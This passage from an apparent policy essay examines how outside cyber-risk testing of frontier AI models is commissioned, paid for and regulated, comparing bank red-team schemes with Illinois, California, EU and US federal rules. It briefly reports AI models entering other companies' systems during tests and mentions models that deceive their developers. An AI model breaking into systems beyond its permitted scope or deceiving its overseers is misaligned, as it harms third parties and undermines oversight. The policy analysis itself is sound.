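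Every repeat test gives a second group of people access to a dangerous model and costs about as much as the original. The second team can work after the launch to avoid delaying it, but any correction would then come too late to affect that release. It would still affect the tester's next verdict.

### Public testing institutes

A government can also run the tests itself. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison by Stein and others of auditing in nine other industries. Public bodies, or private assessors they appoint, tend to do more of the work when the risks are high and the information is sensitive, as is the case with cyber tests. The comparison also suggests that too much public involvement makes the system less efficient. Thurnherr and colleagues add that government agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build new skills, while private firms can adapt faster.

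One proposed middle course is for a government institute to hire private specialists and build tests jointly with them. The specialists work for the government rather than the developer, and the institute can combine its classified knowledge with their skills. This arrangement costs more and takes more coordination.

A publicly funded institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs access to their models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. A law could require developers to hand over their models before release, an option Thurnherr and colleagues mention. Until a country passes such a law, its institute depends on developers for access much as METR does, although it has more political weight.

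International cooperation doesn't necessarily provide several independent opinions either. Adan and colleagues found that in all three published exercises where government institutes tested models together, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. A report that names ten institutes may therefore rest on tests by two or three of them.

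### How regulators oversee attack tests on banks

Financial regulators have overseen security tests by hired attackers for more than a decade. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made such tests compulsory for financial firms that supervisors select, usually at least once every three years.

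A test starts when the supervisor tells a bank that it is due for one. Only a few of the bank's managers know about the test, which is kept secret from the staff who defend its systems. Threat intelligence specialists study which groups might attack the bank and how. A red team then uses those methods against the bank's live systems. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review what happened, and the bank draws up a plan for repairs.

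The bank chooses and pays the testers in all three schemes. The supervisor limits the choice by setting standards for testers, and under CBEST, banks hire accredited firms. DORA lets some firms use their own staff as attackers if the supervisor agrees, but they must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks must always use outside testers. The supervisor must also approve the scope of a DORA test and receives a summary of the findings with the plan for repairs.

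Regulators have left appointment and payment with the bank and rely on inspection instead. A bank can't narrow the test to its best-protected systems or hide the results from its supervisor. It also has less reason than an AI developer to want a mild report, because the test has no pass mark and is meant to find weaknesses, and the bank itself would be the victim if a real attacker found them first. By contrast, if a tester underestimates the risk from an AI model, most of the victims would be people outside the developer.

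The findings of a bank red-team test are also easier to check than a judgment about how hazardous an AI model is. The bank's own logs will confirm whether the red team reached the payment system, and nobody has to estimate how much a moderately skilled attacker would gain. Closely copying the banks' approach would therefore work well for the facts in an AI cyber report and less well for its conclusion.

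Banks also get far more thorough tests. EU rules call for at least 12 weeks of active attack, compared with Irregular's two or three days. A bank can keep trading during the test because it isn't waiting to release anything. An AI developer that had to wait 12 weeks would fall a model behind, since a new one currently comes out about every two months.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review, in which an independent expert examines a firm it regulates. Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator with the same power could leave routine tests to the developer and appoint a tester itself when it doubted a result. It would need to define the grounds for such an order, because developers would object to having a model singled out without a stated reason.

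### What Illinois, California and the EU require

The laws passed so far do much less than the proposed designs. None of the three main texts takes the choice of tester away from the developer.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside check compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | For signatories, if they can find a qualified evaluator |
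| Who chooses? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer may pay market rates | Left open |
| Which conflicts are barred? | Financial interests between the two parties; pay tied to results | Operational or management dependence; pay tied to results | Evaluators must be independent |
| What comes out? | Public summary and redacted report | Tester's yearly report on its methods and changes in funding | Report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
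| Does it cover cyber danger? | Only indirectly | Possibly | Yes |

Illinois has the strictest rule on audits. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers also cover outside assessors, but only require developers to describe how they use them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, applies to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, that neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the results.

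The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework, but does not have to decide how dangerous a model is. If OpenAI promises in its framework to use outside cyber tests "when available and feasible", the auditor can check whether OpenAI kept that promise without repeating Irregular's tests or reviewing its conclusions.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of what cyber testers judge. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert help from a model counts only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful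 human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who used a model to find a way into a power company, and then directed the attack himself, would probably fall outside the definition, even though this is a case of "significant uplift to a moderately skilled attacker".

The law would probably not have required Irregular's break-ins to be reported either. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours about a "critical safety incident", but the term covers only events such as deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported that any such event occurred when the models entered other companies' systems. The duty also applies only to developers, so a tester that caused an accident would not have to report it.

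The ban on financial interests is narrower than it sounds, because the text doesn't define the term. The ban clearly stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while selling services built on Claude. Sequoia's stakes in Irregular and OpenAI would not obviously break the rule, because an investor in both companies is neither the developer nor the auditor.

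SB 315 requires more public disclosure than most testing contracts do. The developer must publish the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The report must also list the auditor's conflicts of interest. State officials can ask for the report, but the bill promises them only the redacted version, which wouldn't let them check whether the redactions were fair.

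California chose a voluntary system in SB 813, under which no developer has to hire a designated "independent verification organization". A state agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for designating these organisations. According to the full text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation has technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest, and must write procedures for suspending or removing a designation.

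The organisations may assess the risks a model poses, which could include cyber risk. But the law defines a covered audit only as a check of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", which was closer to judging how dangerous a model is.

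Legislators also removed the main reason for developers to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an early version under which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. The change weakens demand for audits, but it also removes the temptation for developers to seek legal protection from whoever would certify them most easily.

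A second California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, who must sign up by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the law includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Readers could use the register to check whether a firm such as Irregular is subject to any rules, but it doesn't change who hires the firm.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering judgments of cyber risk. Signatories must assess the risk of cyber offence, among others, and bring in independent external evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that Meta had not signed by January 2026, and that a signatory may go without an evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. The developer runs that search, so it has some influence over whether an evaluator is found.

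### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House accord of September 2026 does not change the incentives, because nobody can enforce its pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification. A company could meet the pledge by keeping its current tester on the same terms.

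Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers undergo an assessment every six months. Assessors licensed through the Department of Commerce would verify that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks, so the bill deals with risk itself. The licence requirement would also make it harder to hire an unqualified or compliant firm. But a developer that releases a model every two months could release three between assessments, so testing before each release would still depend on private contracts.

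The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license the assessors and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Testers would then not have to fear that a developer might sue them over a harsh report. If the protection also covered accidents during tests, it would apply to a firm that carelessly left an internet connection open, and companies broken into by the models it was testing could not sue it.

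Developers are trying to shape these rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", including from cyberattacks, of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A tester who thought a catastrophe likely within a year would have to decide whether that was "imminent", knowing that the client's business depended on the answer. If the developer still chose the tester, the pressure on the verdict would be strongest in cases like this.

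Having someone other than the tester decide how to act on the evidence can reduce that pressure. In the plan for a pooled fund, testers report what they found and how sure they are, and regulators or courts decide what follows. A regulator could then compare a finding with evidence from other developers, which a single tester may never see. The developer would still prefer a mild report, but it would gain less from softer wording and would have a new reason to lobby the regulator.

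### Too few testers, and who controls the regulator

The most practical objection to all these designs is that there are few testers to assign, rotate or license. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI employed only a few hundred people full-time. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Apollo Research had 15 to 20 employees. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the supply further by excluding firms that sell developers other services and people who recently worked for developers.

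Red-team firms can stay independent even when few are qualified, if a regulator appoints and pays them. Suppose only one firm can test how well a model can attack phones. If developers hire it, it has to keep them happy. If a regulator assigns it every such test and pays from a common fund, the firm will get the work whatever it reports, so it has no financial reason to soften its findings. But nobody else has the skill to check its results. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to withdraw the firm's licence, since all testing of that kind would stop.

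Cyber testing may be able to grow faster than other kinds of testing because ordinary security testing is already a mature trade. Firms that banks hire to attack their systems know what a realistic break-in looks like. They know less about getting the best performance out of an AI model, so they could start by reviewing transcripts or repeating part of a test alongside a specialist firm.

The other serious objection is that developers or politicians could gain control of whoever issues the licences. Regulators need technical advice, and most of the people who can give it work for the companies concerned. California's law requires the agency's working groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The competitors will watch each other for unfair advantages, but they all benefit from tests that are quick, cheap and easy to pass.

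A licensing body inside government is exposed to elections, budget cuts and limits on pay. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore suggests that it could be a private non-profit, like the American body that accredits engineering degrees through expert reviews and published criteria. But a private body also needs income, and if that came from voluntary contributions by developers, it would depend on them for money, as the testers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* prefers a non-profit that can revoke accreditation but needs government approval for its standards. If a compulsory levy also funded this body, neither developers nor testers could cut off its income, though a hostile government could still refuse to approve strict standards.

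A regulator could start by repeating a few cyber tests a year, which would take one competent team, a modest budget and a legal right of access to the models. Developers could keep choosing and paying their testers in the meantime, but testers would know that the regulator might test the same model and publish a different result.
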